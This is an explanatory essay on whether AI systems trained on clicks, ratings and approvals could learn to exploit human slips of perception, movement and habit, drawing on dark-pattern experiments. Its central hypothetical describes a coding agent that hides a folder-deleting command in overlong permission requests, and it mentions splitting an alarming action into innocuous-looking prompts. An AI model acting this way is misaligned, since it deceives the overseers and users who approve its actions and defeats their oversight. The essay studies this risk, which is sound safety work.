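# Could AI systems trained on human approval learn to exploit quirks of human perception and movement?

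## Clicks, approvals and ratings as training signals, and what dark patterns are

Developers often train AI systems on human approval. A person picks the better of two answers, gives a reply a thumbs-up, accepts a line of suggested code or allows a software agent to run a command. The developer records these responses and adjusts the system to earn more approval. This works because approval usually tracks quality, but people also tap the wrong button, overlook small or grey items, and click through prompts they have seen many times. Commercial websites have profited from such errors for years through interface designs called dark patterns. Could an AI system trained on approval learn to exploit the same errors without anyone asking it to?

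Suppose a coding agent asks for permission to delete a folder, and a person presses "approve". The person may have read the request and agreed with it, or the request may have appeared under a finger already on its way to another button. In the second case the press is a slip, an action the person did not intend. The log entry is the same in both cases, so if the developer trains on that log, the agent receives the same reward. The person is an overseer, someone whose clicks, approvals or ratings train, select or authorise an AI system's behaviour. The logged press is the feedback signal, the quantity that the developer trains the system to increase.

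### How a choice becomes a reward

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People look at pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts how a person would score an output. After that, human raters are no longer needed. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the final stage, in which the policy (the model in training, or more exactly its rule for choosing what to output) answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimiser gradually changes the policy to get higher scores.

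The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each output a score R and ties the difference between two scores to the chance that a person prefers one output to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, and it makes larger adjustments for less likely choices. When a rater picks A, the gap between the scores widens by an amount proportional to 0.27. When a rater means to pick A but hits B, the gap narrows by an amount proportional to 0.73, so one slip changes the gap almost three times as much as one deliberate vote for A.

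Slips that are equally likely in both directions do limited damage. If one choice in ten flips at random, A's share of the votes drops from 73% to about 68%, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.78, but A still leads. Slips that favor one side are worse because they can create a gap between answers of equal quality. Suppose two answers are equally good, but a tenth of the people who want B hit A instead because A is easier to hit. A then wins 55% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.2 higher than B. If the reward model can detect the feature that made A easier to hit, it will also give higher scores to new outputs with that feature, and the policy will learn to produce them.

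### Whose responses feed back into training

Paid raters are the clearest case of human approval used as a training signal, because their choices are collected for that purpose. They compare outputs as a job, usually on a screen the developer designed.

Ordinary chatbot users may press thumbs-up because they liked an answer, or by accident, and whether that rating is used in training depends on the company. OpenAI, for example, added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal for an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Even a company that doesn't train on ratings can let them shape the product, by testing two versions on the public and keeping the one that users rate higher.

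The shortest documented route from a keystroke to a reward runs through Cursor, a code editor. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the scheme with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which comes to p − 0.25. The model therefore gains by showing a suggestion exactly when more than one programmer in four would take it. (The reward Cursor really uses also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.)

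The reward is the same whatever the programmer's reason for pressing Tab, which is also the key that indents a line. If 20% of programmers want a suggestion, it earns −0.05 on average, so training suppresses it. But if one in ten of the remaining programmers hits Tab by accident, acceptance rises to 28%, the average reward rises to +0.03, and training favours the suggestion. This slip rate is invented, and Jackson and his co-authors don't report one. The results they do report look healthy. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them. The case matters more for its speed and scale. The Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. According to the same account, most other providers trained on fixed datasets or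 paid labelers and released a named model every few months.

How a developer defines "rejected" also matters. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents an open-source version of the same loop, with no reward model. Its plugin reports a rejection if the programmer makes some other edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. Training therefore treats a programmer who looks away for ten seconds the same as one who dislikes the code.

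People who approve an agent's actions are the newest group of overseers and the hardest to classify. An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse an action the agent is about to take, such as deleting a file. The main purpose of an approval is to authorise the action, which it does whether or not anyone trains on it, but it could also be used as a reward. Cursor has extended its training method from code suggestions to its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes serving new versions to users, observing how they respond and aggregating the responses as reward signals. A developer could count approvals among those responses without any technical obstacle. Training on accepted suggestions is established practice, but training on approval prompts is for now only a possibility.

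### Dark patterns

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that make you "buy or sign up for things that ..." (quoted in Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019, *Dark Patterns at Scale*). Brignull now prefers "deceptive patterns", and some of the literature has adopted that term. The concept also appears in laws, including the EU's Digital Services Act and California's privacy statute.

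Later researchers wanted something more exact than "tricks". Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, count as a dark pattern any design choice that subverts, impairs or distorts a user's ability to make autonomous and informed choices, "regardless of the designer's intent". They started from ten existing lists, half from academics and practitioners and half from regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission, and merged 262 overlapping entries into an ontology of 65 types. (The abstract of the published version says 64.) It has five strategies at the top:

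- Sneaking hides, disguises or delays information that matters. A shop slips an item into the basket that the customer never chose.
- Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be, as when a site lets people open an account in a minute and gives them no way to delete it.
- Interface interference uses the layout to privilege some actions over others. The familiar case is a bright "accept" button beside a pale "decline".
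- Forced action makes people do something extra before they can carry on, such as registering for a service that has no need of their details.
- Social engineering plays on cognitive biases and social norms, for instance with a countdown to the end of an offer that simply starts again at zero.

The 25 "meso-level" patterns below the strategies each describe an angle of attack, and the 35 "low-level" patterns each describe a specific means of execution on the screen. The pale "decline" button shows how the levels nest. Its strategy is interface interference, its angle of attack is manipulating the choice architecture, and its means of execution is "false hierarchy", which gives one option more visual weight than another that should be equally prominent. The total number of patterns depends on where one draws the boundaries, so it should not be given much importance. In *A Comprehensive Study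 on Dark Patterns*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified 68 types from their own review of the literature.

Mathur and colleagues made an early measurement of how common these designs are. They built a web crawler that found product pages, put items in the cart and went to the checkout, as a shopper would. It visited about 53,000 product pages on roughly 11,000 popular English-language shopping sites. Software grouped the text the crawler collected into clusters, which the researchers searched for dark patterns. They found 1,818 instances of 15 types on 1,254 sites, or about 11% of the sites visited. More popular sites were more likely to have them. On 183 sites the patterns were outright deceptive. The researchers also found 22 outside companies selling ready-made dark patterns for shops to install.

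Eleven per cent is a lower bound, because the crawler sampled only some of each site's product pages and the method examined only text. It could detect a false "only 2 left in stock" message but not a button that was too pale or too small. It therefore could not detect many of the tricks that exploit perception and movement.

### What the patterns act on

Researchers have mostly sorted dark patterns by what the interface does. For an AI system that learns from people's responses, sorting them by what they change in the person is more useful, and it produces groups that don't match the five strategies.

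Some dark patterns act on visual perception and attention. False hierarchy and what Gray and colleagues call visual prominence both work through salience, the degree to which an element draws the eye by its size, colour, contrast, position or motion. In visual prominence, a distracting element competes with the one the user came for. Advertisements styled to look like ordinary content depend on people not looking closely.

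Very few dark patterns act on movement. Li and colleagues show the best example, an advert at the bottom of a phone screen with a close button so small that people have to tap several times and may open the advert by accident. The ontology of Gray and colleagues has no type defined by a slip of the hand, partly because each low-level definition includes an incorrect expectation that leads to an undesired effect. A person who misses the close button correctly understands what it does but fails to hit it. Brignull's looser wording, about things people "didn't mean to" do, fits this case better.

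Other dark patterns exploit habit. An installer can put the "accept" button for an unrelated program where "continue" normally sits, and people press it because they always press there. Nagging, which means repeating a request until the user gives in, probably also works partly through habit. Some people decide to give in because they are tired of being asked, while others have stopped reading the request. Psychologists use the term "habituation" for this weakening of a response to something seen repeatedly.

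The largest group of dark patterns acts on people's reasoning or emotions. Examples include fake scarcity, countdown timers, misleading reference prices, double negatives and "confirmshaming" (a decline button that reads something like "No thanks, I prefer paying more"). These all give people a bad reason to act or make a good reason harder to find.

Low-level weaknesses are regular errors in perception, movement and habit that change a person's response without changing their reasons. The term is unrelated to the ontology's "low-level patterns", which include countdown timers, even though a timer works on the reasoning of someone who believes it. The boundary between low-level weaknesses and weaknesses in reasoning is not sharp. A pre-ticked box can succeed because people don't notice it, because they leave things as they find them, or because they take the tick for a recommendation, and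 only the last of these involves a reason. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of weakness need different defences. The person persuaded by a bad argument, or an auditor, can reread it, but when someone taps the wrong button there is no argument to reread, and the words on the screen may have been accurate.

### When nobody designed the trick

Unlike definitions that ignore intent, *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (Baroni, Puska and Pereira, 2026) distinguishes deceptive patterns, which are deliberate, from "anti-patterns", which are bad designs that come from inexperience or ignorance. For human designers, this is a reasonable way to separate malice from incompetence, which matters when assigning blame.

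The distinction between deliberate deception and incompetent design doesn't cover designs chosen by an optimiser. In an ordinary A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to random groups of visitors and keeps whichever gets more clicks. Suppose one version happens to have a smaller "sponsored" label on its adverts. More people click because fewer of them notice that they are clicking on an advert, so the company keeps the smaller label. Nobody meant to deceive visitors and the test worked as intended, but visitors are just as misled as if someone had planned it. A policy trained on clicks or approvals can mislead people in the same way, and it has far more variants to try, most of which nobody looks at.

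In *Deception by Design*, the legal scholar Lauren Willis argues that machine-learning systems can learn to deceive customers without any human having designed them to. US federal law and most state laws do not require proof of intent in a deceptive-practices case, but lawyers rely heavily on testimony and company records that reveal intent. If an algorithm found the trick, such records may not exist. Willis proposes testing instead whether customers completed a transaction while holding false beliefs about it. Gray and colleagues similarly define dark patterns by their effect on the user's choice. Testing for effects on people is also the right approach for an AI system, and one can do it without first settling whether a machine can intend anything.

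An optimiser can favour a trick only if the trick appears among the variants and raises the recorded response reliably enough to stand out from the noise. Willis therefore goes too far in holding that algorithms optimised only for profit will "inevitably" deceive wherever deception is profitable.

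## What must hold for an optimiser to find a human weakness

In an invented example, a coding agent writes its own requests for permission. Nearly all are short, but about one in 1,000 is so long that overseers must scroll down to see the end of the command, which deletes a folder. Overseers approve 90% of the short requests and 92% of the long ones, because a few people never scroll down. If the developer trains the agent on approvals, will long requests become more common?

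They will if five conditions hold:

1. The agent controls the feature. It writes the text of the request, so it controls the length.
2. The feature varies. Some requests during training are long and others are short.
3. The feature changes the response measurably. Two extra approvals in every hundred have to stand out from the ordinary scatter in people's answers.
4. Training credits the reward to the feature. The extra approvals have to make long requests more probable, and not just whatever else the agent happened to do on those occasions.
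5. The effect holds across overseers. The agent gains little from a length that hides the command on one person's laptop if everyone else has a taller screen.

The agent does not have to intend anything, and it does not have to know that people skim.

### Control of the display

A model that outputs plain text chooses the wording, length and order, so it can put an awkward fact where people are least likely to read it. An agent may also control when requests appear and how many arrive in a row, which affects habituation. Formatted text adds headings, bold type, tables and links, which give the model direct control over what stands out. Images add colour and contrast, and a synthetic voice adds loudness, speed and stress. None of this lets the model move or shrink a button, so it can't cause most slips of the hand unless it writes the interface itself.

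Models now do that for ordinary users. Anthropic's Claude Artifacts, launched in 2024, let people generate web pages and small tools in a separate window. OpenAI's Intelligent UI, which arrived in ChatGPT with GPT-6 on 7 October 2026, puts the controls inside the answer. The Chinese columnist AI价值官 draws this contrast in *模型长出交互界面，“手搓”AI应用要全面退潮了？* (2026) and adds that the user no longer has to ask for a tool, because the model decides when an answer needs one. The answers can contain buttons, forms and charts (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*), and the rollout covered every tier of ChatGPT (Moon, 2026, *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*).

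With Intelligent UI, ChatGPT can start to display an interface while it is still reasoning or using tools, and then add further results (Fernandez, 2026, *Generative UI*). If a late result pushes a button down the screen, a user may slip and tap something else. The system now partly controls when results appear, but nothing suggests that OpenAI's model has learned to time them to cause such slips.

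Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search engine, can build interactive tools, as ChatGPT can. *Google’s Generated Interfaces Could Compete With Tool Pages* (Southern, 2026) reports that the generated interfaces often beat top search results head to head in Google's own tests. Fernandez lists four toolkits from 2025 and 2026 for developers who want to generate interfaces in their own products: OpenAI's MCP Apps, Google's A2UI, Flutter GenUI and Vercel's AI SDK. In September 2026, the company Thesys released OUI-1, a model specialised for generating interfaces. OpenUI's *Introducing OUI-1* describes training it by supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation, methods that teach a model to imitate examples. A model trained only in that way may copy a dark pattern from its examples, but it is not rewarded for getting more clicks. Controlling the display meets one of the five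 conditions for finding a human weakness, but does not show that the other four hold.

It helps a lot if the developer, not the agent, draws the screen on which people approve the agent's actions. An agent that cannot alter the "allow" and "refuse" buttons cannot make one brighter than the other or place it under a moving thumb. But the agent still supplies the contents of the approval box. In the example above, the developer drew a fair box and the agent filled it with too much text. An agent could also split one alarming action into six that look unremarkable, each with its own prompt.

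It is also getting harder to separate the developer's screen from the model's output. If a model draws a booking form inside its answer, the "continue" button on that form may authorise a payment. Fernandez advises companies to decide in advance which components a model may use and how to handle sensitive actions, which in effect limits how much of the interface the model can design. Preventing the model from changing the screen does not protect users from the developer's own A/B tests.

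### Variation in the outputs

Training cannot reward a long request that the agent never writes. Exploration, the variation in a system's outputs during training, therefore limits what the system can discover. The blog post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* states that the reward function evaluates only the parts of the space that exploration reaches.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the point an exact form. For each output, let w be its probability after a training update divided by its probability before. Let s be a score for some trait of the output, here 1 for a long request and 0 for a short one. The average of s is then the share of requests that are long, which we can call p. One update changes p by the covariance between w and s, a result that biologists know as the Price equation and use to describe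 natural selection. For a trait that an output either has or lacks, the covariance works out to

change in p = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀)

where w₁ is the average of w among long requests and w₀ the average among short ones. If p is zero, the change is zero, however gullible the overseers are. If p is 0.001, the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.001 as well. At p = 0.5 it is 0.25, so the same advantage moves the share 250 times as far.

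Rare features therefore spread slowly and then quickly. Suppose each update raises the odds of a long request by 2%. Long requests take about 120 updates to go from one in 1,000 to one in 100, and someone who reads a few dozen requests at that point will probably see nothing odd. After another 230 updates, half of all requests are long. The blog post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a follow-up to work by the research group Geodesic, illustrates these "rich-get-richer dynamics" with a toy model.

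How often a trick appears at the start depends on where the model's behaviour comes from. A system that varied its layouts at random would rarely produce a pre-ticked box or a pale "decline" button. A language model, however, has learned from pages that people wrote, and Mathur and colleagues found dark patterns on about one shopping site in nine. It may well produce a familiar trick on an early attempt at a checkout page. But if the developer confines every request to a fixed template of 200 characters, the probability p of a long request is zero and stays zero.

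### An effect that stands out

How much a weakness matters depends on what else moves the score. Write the score of an output as

S = Q + B

where Q is the part that tracks real quality and B is the part that comes from a weakness in the overseer. Assume that the two are independent and that each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. A developer now generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest S. On average, the winner's score exceeds the mean partly because its Q is high and partly because its B is high, and the two parts contribute in proportion to their variances:

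share of the gain due to B = var(B) / (var(Q) + var(B))

If Q has a standard deviation of 1 and B has one of 0.5, the share is 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. Picking the best of 16 outputs raises the score by about 1.97, of which 1.58 is quality and 0.39 is weakness, a trade most people would accept.

When an overseer compares two long programs at a glance, for example, differences in real quality barely affect the score. If the standard deviation of Q falls to 0.25 and the weakness stays the same, the weakness's share of the gain becomes its variance divided by the total, 0.25 / 0.3125, or 80%. The best of 16 outputs gains about 0.99, with 0.20 from quality and 0.79 from the weakness. The gain from the weakness has doubled because quality now has less influence on which output wins. On this model, a small flaw in the screen does the most harm where overseers already struggle to judge quality.

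The formula does not include the number of candidates. Picking the best of 1,000 instead of 16 nearly doubles both parts of the gain and leaves the share unchanged. That result depends on the bell curves, and a real weakness probably has a ceiling, since hiding the end of a command can at most win over the people who would have refused after reading it. With a ceiling on B, very heavy selection would have to get more of its gain from Q.

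The formula takes for granted that the scores are known. In practice a system has to learn from yes-or-no responses, which are noisy. How many would a statistician need to tell a 92% approval rate from a 90% one? The usual standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and asks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. These two choices supply the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

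judgements per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.92 − 0.90)² ≈ 3,200

So the statistician needs about 3,200 long requests and 3,200 short ones. Halving the effect to one percentage point roughly quadruples the number.

If only one request in 1,000 is long, there are enough short ones to know their approval rate almost exactly, so the term 0.90 × 0.10 can be ignored. About 1,400 long requests are then enough, but the agent has to write 1.4 million requests to get them. Paid raters would need more than 23,000 hours to rate them all at a minute each. Cursor's Tab model handles that many requests in about five minutes, though it shows no suggestion for some of them. Most training on paid ratings would therefore collect too few ratings to detect a weak and rare trick, while a large consumer product could easily collect enough.

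A learning algorithm is only roughly like this test, and the differences can make weak effects easier or harder to learn. A statistician waits for enough data before deciding, while reinforcement learning adjusts the policy after every batch, with no threshold for significance. An effect far too weak to pass the test therefore still pushes the policy in its direction on average. Chance also moves the policy, so a useless feature can spread for a while. As a useful feature spreads, it appears in more samples and so provides more evidence of its effect, which a test with fixed groups does not allow for. A model can also pool evidence across tasks. If long requests win approval for deleting files and for sending emails, each case strengthens a general tendency to write at length. But developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and the benefit of a weak effect may not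 outweigh the penalty.

The count changes again with a reward model, which may have learned from only thousands of human judgements. The policy can exploit a weakness through millions of outputs scored by that model, much as in a search against a simulated person, but only if the human judgements contain some trace of it. The figure of 1.4 million is best read as an order of magnitude for learning directly from people.

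### Credit for the right feature

Long requests differ from short ones in many ways besides length, and training does not vary length alone. An update makes the higher-scoring outputs more probable, along with everything in them. Soubki and colleagues call one result of this "trait hitchhiking", in which a trait that the reward does not target becomes more common because it tends to occur in outputs that score well.

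They demonstrated it with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, supposedly from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the hints were right. To measure deference, they gave the model 512 questions with two different wrong hints and checked whether its answer changed with the hint. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. This took 100 updates, each with 16 questions and eight responses per question, or 12,800 responses. That is less than a hundredth of 1.4 million, but every training question carried a hint, and following it was well rewarded. The experiment shows how quickly a model can learn a shortcut that nobody set out to reward, but it didn't test human eyesight or attention, because the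 reward came from an answer key.

In our example, long requests might spread by hitchhiking, because the agent writes more when it has done careful work and overseers approve careful work. So if requests grew longer, that would not prove that length fools anyone. To test whether it does, the developer would have to show people the same request with the command in view and out of view.

Training can also fail to credit the action that influenced a rating. An agent might take 50 actions and receive one rating at the end. If training spreads that rating over the whole sequence, one well-timed prompt has only a small effect on the rating, and the other 49 actions add a lot of noise. A reward model that reads only text can't detect a button's colour or when a prompt appeared, so it can reward such features only if they correlate with something in the text. Length is easier to learn than timing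 because it is present in the text.

### Overseers who differ

A trick that works on a few people may not work on average across all users. Devices differ, and a close button that is too small for a thumb may be easy to hit with a mouse. People also differ in how far they rely on an AI system. *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) reviews the research and reports that people confident in their own judgement defer less, and that people under tight deadlines tend to follow the system's advice. Some studies report more trust in AI on simple tasks, and others report more on complex ones. An effect that changes sign between groups can cancel out in the average, unless the system can tell the groups apart and treat them differently.

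Overseers also change with experience. People often stop relying on a system after a few conspicuous errors, which Fan and colleagues call a self-limiting loop. In their simulations of attacks on AI advice, more frequent attacks were not always more effective. They studied trust, with errors caused by an outside attacker. The loop is probably weaker for a low-level weakness, because someone who never noticed the hidden line has no error to remember. There is little research on this. Of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples (inputs built to fool AI models), the same review found only nine that engaged meaningfully with human factors.

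Varied training protects against only some tricks. A policy that trains on one screen for 10,000 updates can learn that screen's peculiarities. If the developer spreads the same updates evenly over ten screens, a trick that depends on one layout earns its reward in only 1,000 of them, while a trick that works on every screen still earns it in all 10,000. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a formal framework for such pressures, called Trait Selection Decomposition, which predicts that more varied training, with computing power held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is to seek reward for its own sake, which here would mean doing whatever gets approved. The prediction is about training environments in general, so applying it to overseers is an extrapolation. If it carries over, varying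 the screens and raters would discourage tricks that exploit a particular app's quirks, but not those that exploit weaknesses most people share.

The blog post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning that is very rare at the start still dominates by the end if training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies the diversity needed by a roughly constant factor.

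Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught them what the model's grader liked and what some other authority liked. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on a single model, and seeking a grader's approval is a much broader trait than hiding a line of text, but the result is a reason not to assume that training always favours the general strategy.

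## What experiments on dark patterns have measured

The size of dark patterns' effects matters because an optimiser will struggle to find a weakness that barely changes people's responses. Researchers have measured many of these effects by showing people different versions of a screen and comparing what they click. In *A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns*, Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty (2026) conclude that dark patterns change behaviour by widely varying amounts. They also conclude that outside interventions have mostly failed to reduce the effects, and that personal characteristics such as age or political affiliation rarely predict who is affected.

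The results vary partly because they group together designs that affect people in very different ways. In experiments that allow a comparison, hiding an option usually changes more answers than making it paler.

### Pressure over several screens

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, ran the best-known of these experiments. Participants filled in a decoy online survey about privacy, then read that they now had an identity-theft protection plan, which was fictitious. It would be free for six months and then billed monthly unless they opted out. A control group got a plain choice between accepting and declining. Slides on the California Privacy Protection Agency's website (2022) show what two other groups saw. In the mild version, the choices were "Accept and Continue (Recommended)" and "Other options". Anyone who picked "Other options" then had to either accept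 the plan or select a statement that they did not wish to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive version began with the same two screens, but people who still declined then saw up to three more, each with extra text and a ten-second countdown, followed by one last prompt.

The mild version more than doubled the share of people who signed up, and the aggressive version raised it about fourfold. According to the University of Chicago Law School, where Strahilevitz teaches, the mild group was also less likely to react with anger. An optimiser rewarded only for sign-ups would therefore settle on the aggressive version. If the reward also includes users' ratings of the experience, their anger lowers the aggressive version's score, and the mild version may score higher. Companies have probably been making such comparisons for years. An early draft of *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*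 suggests that dark patterns are spreading because companies found them profitable in secret A/B tests.

But the experiment reveals little about low-level weaknesses, because the mild version combined a recommendation, a hidden option to decline and a sentence designed to make declining feel foolish. Some participants may have overlooked the option to decline, and others may have decided that protecting their credit history sounded sensible, but the sign-up rate includes both groups without distinguishing them.

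### Options out of sight

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, varied the design of cookie-consent pop-ups one feature at a time. Their 40 participants installed a browser extension that added the pop-ups to the websites they visited in daily life, and each participant saw every design four times. Some designs had "accept all" and "reject all" buttons on the first page. Others had only "accept all", and people who wanted to refuse had to follow a link to another page. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised acceptance by 22.0 percentage points when the pop-up blocked the website and by 23.1 points when it was a banner that people could ignore.

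That is a very large effect by the standards of a feedback signal. Suppose that half of all people accept when both buttons are present and 72% accept when one is missing. In the Bradley–Terry model, this change is worth 0.94 points of reward, almost as much as the one-point gap that gave the better answer a 73% chance of winning in the earlier example. It is also easy to detect. The formula that called for about 3,200 judgements per version to tell 92% approval from 90% calls for only 73 here. (The true number is somewhat higher, because answers from the same person tend to resemble each other.)

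The effect may have arisen because people didn't know they could refuse, or because they knew and didn't bother with the extra click. Participants' comments fit both explanations. Some felt that the pop-up "forced them to accept", although the option to refuse was on the second page. The four people who always accepted were apathetic about privacy and "just did it to make the window go away". The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, and a system trained on the clicks couldn't either.

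The extension also recorded that people never left the first page in 93.1% of interactions. On 384 of the 560 occasions when a pop-up displayed a scrollable list of companies or purposes, people did not scroll at all. In the earlier example of a coding agent, it was assumed that only a few overseers would fail to scroll to the end of a long command. Not scrolling was more common among these participants, but someone who wants to read a news article has much less reason to scroll than someone deciding whether to delete a folder.

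Putting the list of companies on the first page lowered acceptance by 20 points, and putting the list of purposes there lowered it by about 9. Hiding these lists therefore removes a reason to refuse. Showing both lists together lowered acceptance by only 12 points, so more information did not always mean fewer acceptances.

The sample was small, at forty people, and most were young, university-educated and recruited through a computer science mailing list. Nouwens and colleagues consider them a best case because they should understand consent pop-ups better than most people. The 95% confidence interval for the blocking pop-up's effect is about 15 to 29 points, so the effect is clearly real but its size is uncertain.

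A larger field experiment found a smaller effect. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, also used a browser extension, which showed Americans one of six consent banners at random as they visited thousands of websites over a week. Where technically possible, the extension passed each choice on to the website, so the choices had consequences. Hiding "reject all" behind a settings menu reduced rejections by 17.8% on sites that people were asked to visit, but by only 9.4%, about half as much, on sites they chose themselves. Experiments that ask people to visit particular sites may therefore overestimate the effect in everyday use.

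In everyday browsing, many people closed the banner without choosing anything, which was the second most common response after accepting everything. While 52.2% of participants believed that closing the banner meant rejecting cookies, most American websites treat it as acceptance, so they can record consent from people who believe they have refused. The same error can occur whenever a feedback signal is inferred from inaction, as when the code-completion plugin reports a rejection after ten seconds without a keypress.

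### Colour, size and position

Farronato and colleagues also tested purely visual changes, which had little effect. Moving "accept all" to the top of the list raised acceptance by at most 3.8%, and greying out the other options raised it by less than 2%. In everyday browsing, 61% of people accepted the neutral banner, so greying out would bring acceptance to 63% at most. An experimenter would need more than 9,000 answers per version to detect that difference reliably, over 100 times as many as to detect the effect of the missing button in the smaller study.

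Other researchers have found that a grey button can have a much larger effect. In *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025) recruited people in the UK to review the website of an invented investment product called BeanStocks. A pop-up then invited them to invest at least £10. The control group saw a green "Proceed to payment" button and a red "Reject" button. A second group saw the same text with "Reject" in light grey. A third group could decline only by choosing an option worded to shame them. For a fourth, declining was harder than accepting, a design known as a "roach motel". Among the 2,252 people in the final sample, the grey button was the most effective of the three dark patterns.

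Three differences between the experiments could explain why a grey button had a much larger effect for BeanStocks. The control group's red button was conspicuous and perhaps suggested caution, so switching to grey removed a strong cue as well as adding a weak one. A grey button can also look disabled, and thinking that "Reject" doesn't work has much the same effect as not being able to find it. Finally, nearly everyone has answered hundreds of cookie banners and knows roughly what they want from them, whereas nobody had seen BeanStocks before. This last explanation matters most for AI oversight, because overseers constantly have to judge things they haven't seen before, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

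A third large study, *(Un)informed Consent* by Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), is closer to Zac and colleagues than to Farronato and colleagues. It first varied where a cookie notice appeared on a website, then used the position that drew the most responses to compare notices with and without a highlighted "accept" button, among other designs. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness*, a 2023 review of research on the EU's privacy law, reports that the study had over 80,000 users and describes the effects of a lower-left position, highlighting and preselected options as relatively high. Position affects whether people respond as well as what they answer. In the study by Nouwens and colleagues, people ignored the banner 106 times and the blocking pop-up only 28 times, yet those who answered accepted equally often. A developer who trains only on recorded answers would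 not see the difference in how often people ignored the notice.

A button's size and placement draw the eye as well as its colour, but researchers often treat bright colour as the only visual trick. In *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025) took screenshots of cookie banners from a list of 2,579 websites. They ran them through DeepRare, a computer-vision model that estimates salience, or how strongly each part of an image attracts attention. Of the banners that complied with EU law, 38% drew the eye towards "accept". The earlier method of looking only for highlighted buttons would have identified 27%. A button's salience correlated with its size, its placement and whether it looked like a plain link.

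Grossman and colleagues prefer this method to experiments on people, for plausible reasons. Many experiments are small, and participants may trust researchers with their data more than they would trust a website. Years of banners with no real choice have also trained people to click "accept" without reading, so a bright button can have less effect. But a salience score can't replace an experiment, since the grey buttons in the study by Farronato and colleagues presumably made "accept" more salient and hardly changed what people chose. Habit may partly explain that weak result, but it can't fully explain it, because more than a third of people did something other than accept the neutral banner. Showing banners at most once every ten minutes instead of at most once an hour also made no significant difference, although one week is short compared with years of practice.

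Sound can influence choices in a similar way to colour. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025) describes experiments with synthetic female voices speaking Mandarin. Vocal emphasis raised the share of listeners who picked the promoted option, whichever kind of voice they heard. Friendly and emotional voices also raised it at moderate intensity, but were less effective when exaggerated. In a question-answering scenario, an emotional voice lowered average trust from 4.41 to 3.47. Rewarding an optimiser for listeners' choices would therefore favour a moderate tone, which a reviewer is also less likely to find suspicious.

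### Who is affected

A trick is more useful to an optimiser if it works on nearly everyone. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that people with less education were more vulnerable to mild dark patterns. Zac and colleagues expected to confirm this, but found that neither education nor income made a statistically significant difference to the effect of their dark patterns. Older people were slightly more susceptible to the grey button and to shaming, and less susceptible to the roach motel, perhaps because they were more patient.

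The two studies may disagree because they tested different kinds of tricks. The mild version of the identity-theft offer had a confusing second screen, where people who read more carefully could have an advantage, but a grey button contains nothing difficult to read. If this is right, education should protect people better against confusing wording than against low-level tricks, though there is too little data to be confident. Zac and colleagues point to another difference, which is that participants in the earlier experiment hardly reacted to the price of the plan. This suggests that many didn't believe they would have to pay.

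A null result of this kind is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a researcher splits a sample into two equal halves by education and compares the effect of a dark pattern in each. The difference between the halves has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so a sample just big enough to detect the overall effect is too small to detect a moderate difference between groups. In *Deceptive, Disruptive, No Big Deal*, Seaborn, Wang and colleagues (2024) found no link with age, gender or education among 30 Japanese shoppers. With 30 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a weaker one. Schaffner and colleagues provide better evidence, because they found that such correlations are uncommon across many experiments.

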